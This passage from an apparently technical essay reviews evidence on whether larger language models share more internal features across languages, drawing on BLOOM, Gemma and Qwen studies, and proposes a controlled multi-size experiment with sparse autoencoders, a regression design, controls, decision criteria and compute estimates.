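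$$S = \overline{\cos}(\text{translations}) - \overline{\cos}(\text{unrelated verses in different languages})$$

where $\overline{\cos}$ is the average cosine similarity. The score rose with model size. A second score, for how much more similar verses are when they are in the same language, fell. Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results.

This is probably the best evidence outside dictionaries that larger models share more across languages. It uses a well-matched family and subtracts a baseline. But the Bible is an unusual choice of text, because the training data may contain the same verse many times in several languages, and larger models tend to memorize more. Zeng and colleagues also averaged over tokens and used cosine similarity. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* shows that the result of this combination depends on text length. All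 the BLOOM models split the verses into the same tokens, which should limit this problem but may not remove it.

In *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training*, Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024) got a different result with the three smallest BLOOM models. They studied grammatical properties, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. For each language, they trained a simple classifier to find the 50 entries of the activation vector that carried the most information about a property, then counted how many of the 50 were the same in another language. For most of training, the overlap was higher in the 560-million-parameter model than in the models with 1.1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters.

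However, the measure favours small models. Two random sets of 50 entries from a vector of length $d$ share $50/d$ of their members on average, which is 4.9% for the smallest model (1,024 entries) but only 2.4% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model (2,048 entries). The smallest model's average overlap for grammatical case was 7%, not far above chance. Overlap was higher for number and gender, so chance probably can't explain the whole result, but each model's score should be corrected for it.

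The changes during training are also hard to interpret. Overlap rose steadily only in the largest of the three models. It almost disappeared at one late checkpoint of the smallest model and at an earlier checkpoint of the 1.1-billion-parameter model, which later recovered. Both checkpoints also performed badly in English. Faulty files are a plausible cause, since Wang and colleagues had already removed several duplicate checkpoints and another research group excluded some that seemed corrupted.

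The overlap seems to measure something useful. After training on a task in English, the models did better in languages that overlapped more with English, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.72 between overlap and performance.

*Same Neurons, Different Languages* (2022) also found less overlap in larger architectures, but more overlap for languages with more training text. It covered 43 languages in multilingual BERT and two sizes of XLM-R, models that fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one.

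These results don't directly contradict those of Zeng and colleagues. A larger model could represent the content of a verse more similarly across languages while spreading grammatical information over more neurons. Neurons also differ from features, because a single feature can be spread over many neurons.

### Limited capacity

There is good theoretical reason to expect smaller models to share more. A large model has room to store "house", "casa" and "Haus" separately, while a small one may have to use the same representation for all three. In *Identifying Necessary Elements for BERT's Multilinguality*, Dufter and Schütze (2020) found that limited capacity made small BERT models more multilingual, and that excess parameters could make models less so.

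Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, looked for signs of sharing across languages during the training of BLOOM. They chose 200 concepts, such as "earthquake", and collected sentences with and without each one. For each concept and language, they ranked the MLP neurons by how well their activity predicted that a sentence contained the concept. In the 560-million-parameter model, the overlap between two languages' top 500 neurons grew during training to about one sixth. The model has roughly 100,000 MLP neurons, so two random sets of 500 would overlap by about 0.5%.

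The neurons also affected what the model wrote. Riemenschneider and Frank set the top 500 neurons for a concept in Spanish to their typical values for that concept, then let the model write without a prompt. Early in training, the model mostly wrote about the concept in Spanish, but late in training it mostly did so in English.

Riemenschneider and Frank interpret the growing overlap as compression, meaning that the model first learns each language separately, then merges the representations to save space. The pattern fits this explanation, but it would also fit a model that simply learns over time which words mean the same thing. If lack of space were the main cause, the 7.1-billion-parameter model should share less than the smallest one after the same amount of text. Riemenschneider and Frank used the larger model to confirm the trends, not to compare the amounts of sharing. Contrary to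 the lack-of-space prediction, Zeng and colleagues found more sharing in larger models, at least by their score.

Both effects may be real. Limited capacity could force a small model to merge languages, while a larger model could be better at recognizing that two sentences mean the same thing. If so, the trend could change direction depending on which sizes are compared and how much text the models were trained on. For example, a small model trained on very little text might never need to merge languages.

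More recent work suggests that sharing can increase without any change in model size. In *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined 20 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in six languages. They counted a neuron as important for a language if removing it noticeably changed the model's output on sentences in that language. They divided the number of neurons important for all six languages by the average number, per language, that were important for that language but not for all six. This ratio rose from Qwen1.5-7B to Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B, and rose similarly in other groups of models of about the same size. Within these groups, its average correlation with multilingual test results was 0.92.

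A correlation based on about three models per group is weak evidence by itself, although the pattern repeats across groups. The ratio is also sensitive to each model's weakest language. A neuron that is important for five languages but not for Swahili counts as unshared, so better Swahili training alone could raise the ratio. Still, the newer models differ from the older ones mainly in how they were trained, and the result fits Lindsey and colleagues' suggestion that more capable models share more across languages.

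### Testing features by changing them

Bogdanov and Huang's swapping test showed that languages can share a feature without using it in the same way. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with features that seem to start translation. It used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B, with public dictionaries of about 16,000 features per layer.

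They searched for features in four settings: English to Chinese with English instructions, Chinese to English with Chinese instructions, Chinese to Japanese with Chinese instructions, and Chinese to Japanese with English instructions. In each setting, they proceeded in three steps:

1. Using 98 examples, they found features that were strongly active in more than 60% of cases at key positions in the prompt.
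2. They switched off each feature and kept it only if this moved the model's activations in a consistent direction.
3. For features that passed in all four settings, they used 862 other examples to test translation quality with the feature switched off and with its activation doubled.

The four settings each produced 42 to 83 features in Gemma 2 and 45 to 206 in Gemma 3. Coincidentally, both models had 22 features that appeared in all four settings. A real translation switch should improve translation when doubled and damage it when switched off. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that only one of the 22 features in each model met this standard.

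The table shows how those two features, and one that failed, changed the score on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. The ranges cover the four settings.

| Feature | Activation doubled | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, layer 10 (survived) | +2.3 to +5.2 | −0.5 to −5.9 |
| Gemma 3, layer 20 (survived) | +0.6 to +2.2 | −3.3 to −4.2 |
| Gemma 3, layer 12 (failed) | −1.4 to −6.4 | −10.5 to −19.7 |

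The two remaining features also worked in many settings beyond those used to find them. Nguyen and colleagues tested 23 combinations of source, target and instruction language, including Arabic, Russian and Vietnamese. Doubling the Gemma 2 feature improved translation in all 23, and doubling the Gemma 3 feature improved it in all but one.

One in 22 is probably too low as an estimate of how many features affect the output in several languages. The failed feature in the table matters in all four settings, since translation gets much worse without it, but turning it up doesn't improve translation. Six other Gemma 3 features, but no other Gemma 2 features, had effects in the expected direction in all eight tests. The effects of these six were smaller, and some of the six may be the same signal passing from one layer to the next. The share of features that pass therefore depends on the standard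 used, and a comparison across model sizes would have to fix that standard in advance.

This study can't reveal a size trend, because the two models come from different generations and have different dictionaries. Gemma 3 usually started 8 to 18 COMET points ahead of Gemma 2, which left less room for improvement and may explain why doubling its feature helped less. In a comparison of model sizes, a larger model could likewise seem to have weaker shared features only because it already translates well. Tests that switch features off are less affected by the starting score, although a larger model might have more backup mechanisms that hide the damage.

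### What agreement or disagreement would mean

The table gives the most likely explanation for some possible results of applying all these methods to models of several sizes from one family.

| Result as models get larger | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Overlap in a common dictionary, retrieval and the share of features that survive testing all rise | Larger models share more and use what they share in more similar ways |
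| CKA rises, but retrieval and overlap do not | The languages are arranged more similarly, but along separate directions |
| Retrieval rises, but overlap in the common dictionary does not | The common dictionary hides a real difference by pushing the models towards the same features |
| Overlap rises, but the share of features that survive testing does not | More features are active in both languages, but they are no more likely to have the same effect |
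| Overlap stays level, but shared features have stronger effects on the output | The same amount of sharing accounts for more of the computation |
| Nothing rises | Anthropic's gap came from the dictionaries or from something particular to its two models |

So far, researchers have applied only the activation and neuron measures across the sizes of a well-matched multilingual family, and the results conflict. The rise that Zeng and colleagues found in BLOOM makes a real trend more plausible, but they measured whole patterns of neuron activity, so their result can't confirm that the number of shared features doubles.

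Full agreement would still leave the cause open, because better training could raise all of these measures together.

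## A controlled experiment that could establish the trend

Every comparison so far has varied something besides model size, used too few sizes, or given each model too few dictionaries. A better experiment would use models that differ only in size, train the same range of dictionaries on each, and test whether the larger models still share more features across languages. The table describes one workable version.

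| Part of the design | Choice | Error it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes | 250 million, 500 million, 1 billion, 2 billion and 4 billion parameters | Two models falling in the expected order by luck |
| Model training | The same 200 billion tokens in five languages, one tokenizer, no distillation or fine-tuning | Differences in data and training method |
| Repeated runs | Three at each size | Variation between runs that looks like an effect of size |
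| Dictionaries | Three widths, three L0 values and two seeds for every model | A result that depends on one matching rule or one lucky seed |
| Dictionary training text | Equal amounts of all five languages | Missing features for less common languages |
| Test texts | 1,000 passages in human translation, all about equally long | Translation errors and effects of text length |
| Baseline | Unrelated passages in the same two languages | Features that fire on almost any text |
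| Layers | 25%, 50% and 75% of each model's depth | Picking the best-matching layer afterwards |

### The models

The five languages could be English, French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese, which use four scripts and form ten pairs. Each language would have 40 billion tokens. All the models need the same tokenizer because tokenization affects how a model represents different languages, as *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) reports.

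With equal training text, the smallest model gets 800 tokens per parameter and the largest gets 50. Saved checkpoints would help separate size from ability. A researcher could compare a 4-billion-parameter model partway through training with a finished 1-billion-parameter model that predicts new text equally well. If both models share features across languages to the same extent, size probably matters mainly because it makes models better at prediction. The comparison is approximate because models usually improve when the learning rate falls at the end of training, and the unfinished model has not reached that stage.

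No released suite meets all these requirements. BLOOM comes close, but it has only one run at each size. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that most models have this limitation, and that the available models are not a representative sample because developers build them for particular research or commercial purposes. But training a new suite is realistic. *ATLAS* (2025), a study of how multilingual models scale, describes 774 training experiments with models from 10 million to 8 billion parameters.

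### Why sentences don't count as replications

Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives the example of a researcher who simulates a million data packets in one run of a network and reports a sample size of one million. The sample size is actually one, because all the packets come from the same run. Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. Scoring two language models on thousands of sentences has the same problem. It gives a precise measure of how much each model's features overlap across languages, but only one comparison between a smaller and a larger model.

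Suppose a researcher trains $R$ models at each of two sizes and scores each model on $n$ texts. If scores vary between runs with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ and between texts with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{text}}$, the difference between the two sizes has a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{R}\left(\sigma_{\text{run}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{text}}^2}{n}\right)}$$

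Adding texts shrinks only the second term. With invented values of 0.02 for runs and 0.15 for texts, one run per size and 300 texts give a result of 0.031. Increasing the number of texts to 30,000 lowers it only to 0.028, while keeping 300 texts and using three runs per size lowers it to 0.018.

Nobody has measured how much feature overlap varies between training runs, but other scores vary a good deal. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and found that variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling variation that error bars usually reflect. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was mostly consistent within each size, but two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, and both had sudden jumps in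 training loss. Training only one of those two would have given a misleading picture of that size, so an experiment that repeated runs only for its smallest models would risk missing such outliers among the larger ones.

The seeds in *PolyPythias* changed both the starting weights and the way the training text was divided into batches. In the new experiment, the first run at every size should use the same data order, the second run at every size should use another, and so on. Researchers can then compare sizes within each data order, which removes some of the noise.

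Repeated runs at only two sizes would still not be enough. If a developer chose a poor learning rate for the larger size, it would harm the results of all three runs at that size in the same way. With five sizes, one badly chosen setting is much less likely to produce a steady trend. Checkpoints from a single run don't count as extra models, because they share the same training history.

With the same invented variation between runs, one run at each of the five sizes would estimate the change in overlap per doubling of model size with a 95% margin of about ±0.020. Three runs at each size would reduce the margin to ±0.008. Either design would detect a rise from 0.20 to 0.40 across the whole range, which is 0.05 per doubling. The repeated runs are needed to detect a much smaller trend, or to show that there isn't one.

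### Dictionaries and texts

Each model gets TopK dictionaries with 16,384, 65,536 and 262,144 features, and each size is trained at an L0 of 30, 100 and 300. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the best dictionaries for two small models at an L0 near 200, which is within this range. Two seeds for each combination make 18 dictionaries per layer, or 54 per model. Every dictionary trains on the same billion tokens. The widest ones may need more, so the researchers should train a few of them for twice as long and check that the overlap stays the same.

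Human translation needs some care, because translators may use language models. Enevoldsen and colleagues had native speakers translate their mathematics problems and allowed them to use language models, which all of them did. Such translations may follow the English wording more closely than unaided ones, which could raise the overlap. Every model is given the same texts, so this would probably affect the overall scores more than the trend. The passages must also be absent from the training data.

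It is better to choose passages whose five versions all have between 80 and 120 tokens than to cut every translation to the same number of tokens, which would remove content from some languages and not others. The main score uses only the last token, where TopK gives every text the same number of active features. A second score counts features that fire on any of 64 randomly chosen tokens in each version, to check whether features accumulating over the text affect the trend.

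The outcome $y$ is the shared fraction, corrected for the fraction $\varphi_0$ that unrelated passages share. The researchers should also report $\varphi_0$ for each model size. Zhou and colleagues found that shuffled baselines for CKA stayed near zero as the training data grew, so the correction made little difference in their experiments. Feature baselines are often well above zero, so a change in them could matter much more.

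### Separating model size from dictionary width

After averaging over the passages, the researchers have one corrected score for each dictionary and language pair. At each relative depth, they can fit this regression:

$$y_{rdp} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\log_2 N_r + \beta_2\log_2 W_d + \beta_3\log_2 K_d + \gamma_p + u_r + v_d + w_{rp} + \varepsilon_{rdp}$$

Here $r$ is the training run, $d$ the dictionary, $p$ the language pair, $N$ the number of parameters, $W$ the width and $K$ the L0. $\beta_1$ is the change in overlap when model size doubles while width and L0 stay the same. $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ are the changes when width or L0 doubles, and $\gamma_p$ allows some language pairs to overlap more than others.

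The terms $u_r$, $v_d$ and $w_{rp}$ are random effects, offsets that the regression assumes vary randomly around zero. All the scores from a training run share $u_r$, and all the scores from a dictionary share $v_d$, which includes the effect of the dictionary's seed. The random effects keep the regression from treating hundreds of scores from one model as hundreds of independent results.

The offset $w_{rp}$ accounts for a run that does unusually well or badly on one language pair in all its dictionaries. Enevoldsen and colleagues included a similar term for each combination of model and language. Their analysis explained 92% of the variation between languages but only 23% of the variation in how particular models did in particular languages, so these deviations are hard to predict from a model's general characteristics.

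The regression can separate the effect of model size from that of dictionary width only if the two vary independently. In the invented example below, the researcher doubles the dictionary width whenever the model size doubles. Three explanations fit the measured overlap exactly, but they predict different scores for dictionaries of equal width.

| Model size | Width used | Measured overlap | At width 16,000, if only size matters (+0.02 per doubling) | At width 16,000, if size adds 0.05 and width subtracts 0.03 | At width 16,000, if only width matters (+0.02 per doubling) |
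|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 16,000 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 billion | 32,000 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 4 billion | 64,000 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

More texts or seeds wouldn't help, because every extra measurement would still pair the larger model with the wider dictionary. In general, if width grows as $N^\alpha$, the overlap changes by

$$\beta_1 + \alpha\beta_2$$

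with each doubling of model size, and the data reveal only this sum. A less than perfect relationship also causes trouble. If log size and log width have a correlation of 0.95, the uncertainty in each coefficient is about 3.2 times as large as it would be with no correlation. Giving every model the same three widths makes the correlation zero.

There is no single fair way to match dictionaries, but the same formula can estimate the trend under each matching rule from the same set of dictionaries. Equal width means $\alpha = 0$. An equal expansion factor means an $\alpha$ of about 1/3, if the length of the activation vectors grows roughly as the cube root of model size. Width that grows in proportion to model size means $\alpha = 1$. Model size and dictionary width each span a 16-fold range here, so even this rule stays within the tested widths. The researchers can also use the reconstruction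 errors to find the $\alpha$ that keeps the error equal.

The regression assumes that each doubling has the same effect. The researchers should check this by plotting the average for each size and letting $\beta_1$ differ between widths and between language pairs. Anthropic's gap was largest for the pairs with Chinese, and a single average could hide a repeat of that pattern.

### Controls

An untrained model of each size shows what the measurement produces when a model has learned nothing. *PolyPythias* includes checkpoints from before the first training step, and van der Wal and colleagues used them as a random baseline in their tests. Translations can still overlap a little more than unrelated texts in an untrained model, because they share numerals and some names. But if this overlap rises with size as steeply as in the trained models, the trend comes from the vector lengths or the dictionaries.

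A model trained only on English is a more demanding control because it has learned useful features but not how English relates to Chinese. Any overlap it shows above the baseline must come from shared pieces of text, general features of language, or foreign text that slipped into its training data, so filtering that data is important.

The researchers must decide how much English to train this control on. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) faced the same choice in *Double Trouble*. They trained 40 models with 310 million parameters, all with the same architecture and tokenizer, to find out whether learning a second language changes how a model represents English concepts. Some comparisons matched the English-only and bilingual models on the amount of English, and others on the total amount of training. They used the differences between English-only models with different seeds as a reference.

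In all four versions of the comparison, bilingual models differed from English-only ones by more than this reference. The median excess was 0.16 or 0.18 when the amount of English was equal, depending on whether the models had read the same English documents, and 0.53 or 0.32 when total training was equal. Matching the amount of English seems better, because the control then differs from the multilingual model only in the added languages and the training spent on them. The control at each model size would therefore train on 40 billion tokens of English.

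The experiment also needs a causal test, because a model can activate the same feature in two languages but use it differently in each. The researchers can adapt Bogdanov and Huang's swapping test, using one standard dictionary setting. They would replace an English passage's feature values with those from its Chinese translation or from an unrelated Chinese passage, and compare how much each swap changes the model's predictions for the next sentence.

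In the original study, matching values did less damage than the controls in 25 of 28 comparisons, but these covered only seven layers across five models. The new test should cover every run and encode the activations on the scale used to train the dictionary. Since larger models may be harder to damage in general, the test should compare model sizes by the ratio between the damage from matching values and the damage from the controls.

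### Deciding in advance what would count

Krishnamachari recommends choosing one primary measure before the experiment and reporting the secondary ones whether or not they are favourable. That rule is especially important here because three depths, ten language pairs, nine dictionary settings and two ways of counting features give 540 possible trends, some of which would probably rise by chance.

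The primary measure could be the last-token score at 50% depth, averaged over all language pairs. The researchers also need to decide how small a trend would still be interesting. A reasonable threshold is 0.01 per doubling, or 0.04 from the smallest model to the largest. They would then calculate the trend and its 95% interval under each matching rule and apply the following criteria:

- The result supports the trend if the whole interval is above 0.01 under every rule.
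- It points to a dictionary effect if the interval is above 0.01 under one rule and below 0.01 under another.
- It counts against a meaningful trend if the interval stays between −0.01 and 0.01 under every rule.
- Sharing falls with size if the interval is below −0.01 under every rule.
- Anything else leaves the question undecided.

The invented results below show how this would work. The numbers are changes in overlap per doubling of model size.

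| Runs per size | Equal width | Equal expansion factor | Width proportional to size | Margin | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.030 | +0.027 | +0.020 | ±0.008 | Supports the trend |
| 3 | +0.020 | +0.010 | −0.010 | ±0.008 | Dictionary effect |
| 3 | +0.001 | +0.001 | 0.000 | ±0.008 | No meaningful trend |
| 1 | +0.015 | +0.013 | +0.010 | ±0.020 | Undecided |

In the second row, a researcher who used only dictionaries of equal width would have reported a clear increase. The experiment should check L0 in the same way, by comparing the trend at equal L0 with the trend when L0 increases with model size.

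If overlap rises just as steeply in the untrained or English-only models, the increase does not come from learning several languages. If the trend disappears when the researchers leave out one model size or one outlying run, the result is inconclusive. If overlap rises but the causal test shows no difference between matching and unrelated values, larger models activate more of the same features across languages, but Anthropic's broader statement about shared circuitry would remain unsupported.

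### Cost

This design would take a great deal of compute with cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic used. Ameisen and colleagues estimated 3,844 H100-hours for one with 5 million features on a 9-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a single model would need about 34,600 H100-hours for nine transcoders, one for each combination of three widths and three L0 values, with no repeated seeds.

Ordinary SAEs take much less compute to train, because they have only one output direction per feature and the researcher can train them on a few layers instead of all of them. In the 9-billion-parameter model, 5 million features come to about 119,000 per layer. By the same arithmetic, training an SAE of that size on one layer would take about 9 hours with the same amount of text. Training nine SAEs on each of three layers would take about 230 hours, plus roughly 30 hours to run the model and collect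 its activations.

The next table applies this arithmetic to the whole design, assuming about six operations per parameter for each training token and the speed implied by Ameisen and colleagues' estimates.

| Item | H100-hours |
|---|---|
| 15 multilingual models, 200 billion tokens each | 15,500 |
| 5 English-only models, 40 billion tokens each | 1,000 |
| 1,350 SAEs for these models and 5 untrained ones, 1 billion tokens each | 2,100 |
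| Total | 18,600 |

The full experiment would therefore take little more than half the GPU time needed for nine cross-layer transcoders on one 9-billion-parameter model. The actual time would probably be higher than estimated, because some runs fail and few groups use their chips as efficiently as the estimates assume. Harrasse and colleagues needed thousands of GPU-hours for their much smaller models and cross-layer transcoders.

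Training the models takes most of the compute, so training fewer dictionaries would save little. Training one model at the largest size instead of three would save about 5,300 hours, but it would leave the most influential point in the regression without a repeat.

SAEs and cross-layer transcoders describe different aspects of a model, so they could show different trends. Training a few cross-layer transcoders on the smaller models would test this. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that each one takes about 210 hours for a 2-billion-parameter model, so this would add only a few percent to the total.

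### A cheaper version

Researchers could begin without training anything, because McDougall and colleagues have released SAEs with a range of widths and L0 targets for the five Gemma 3 sizes, including 240 residual-stream SAEs for the base models alone. Running the test passages through the five models would probably take less than a day on one large GPU. Researchers could then use the regression to estimate how strongly width and L0 affect the overlap, and to check whether any difference between the Gemma models remains under every matching rule. This would already be a big improvement, since Karne varied width and L0 only in the 27-billion-parameter model.

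Bolik and colleagues give the L0 targets for the three settings as ranges (10–20, 30–60 and 60–150), so the regression should use the L0 measured for each dictionary. They also note that these SAEs use Matryoshka training, which trains progressively larger parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on their own. The smallest part tends to hold broad features and the rest more specific ones. A wide dictionary of this kind might keep a general feature for "large" as well as separate ones for each language, so width could have less effect than in ordinary SAEs. McDougall and colleagues list as an open question whether this training solves feature splitting.

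However, comparing the Gemma models can't isolate the effect of size. Across the four sizes from 1 to 27 billion parameters, the logarithms of model size and number of training tokens have a correlation of 0.98, so the regression could hardly separate their effects. Each size also has only one training run.

BLOOM avoids the problem with training data for its five sizes up to 7.1 billion parameters, but it would need new dictionaries. Training the same 54 SAEs for each model would take about 470 H100-hours. Bogdanov and Huang's entire study, with 156 much smaller SAEs, took about 60 hours on one consumer GPU, so almost any research group could run a reduced version.

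With one run per size and the same invented variation between runs, the BLOOM experiment would have a margin of about ±0.023 per doubling. It could detect a rise from 0.20 to 0.40 between the smallest and largest models (about 0.055 per doubling), but it could not rule out a smaller trend. The real variation between runs could be larger or smaller, and *PolyPythias* can't provide an estimate because its models were trained only on English. Training three or four small multilingual models that differ only in their seeds would give a first estimate, and would be sensible before paying for the full experiment.
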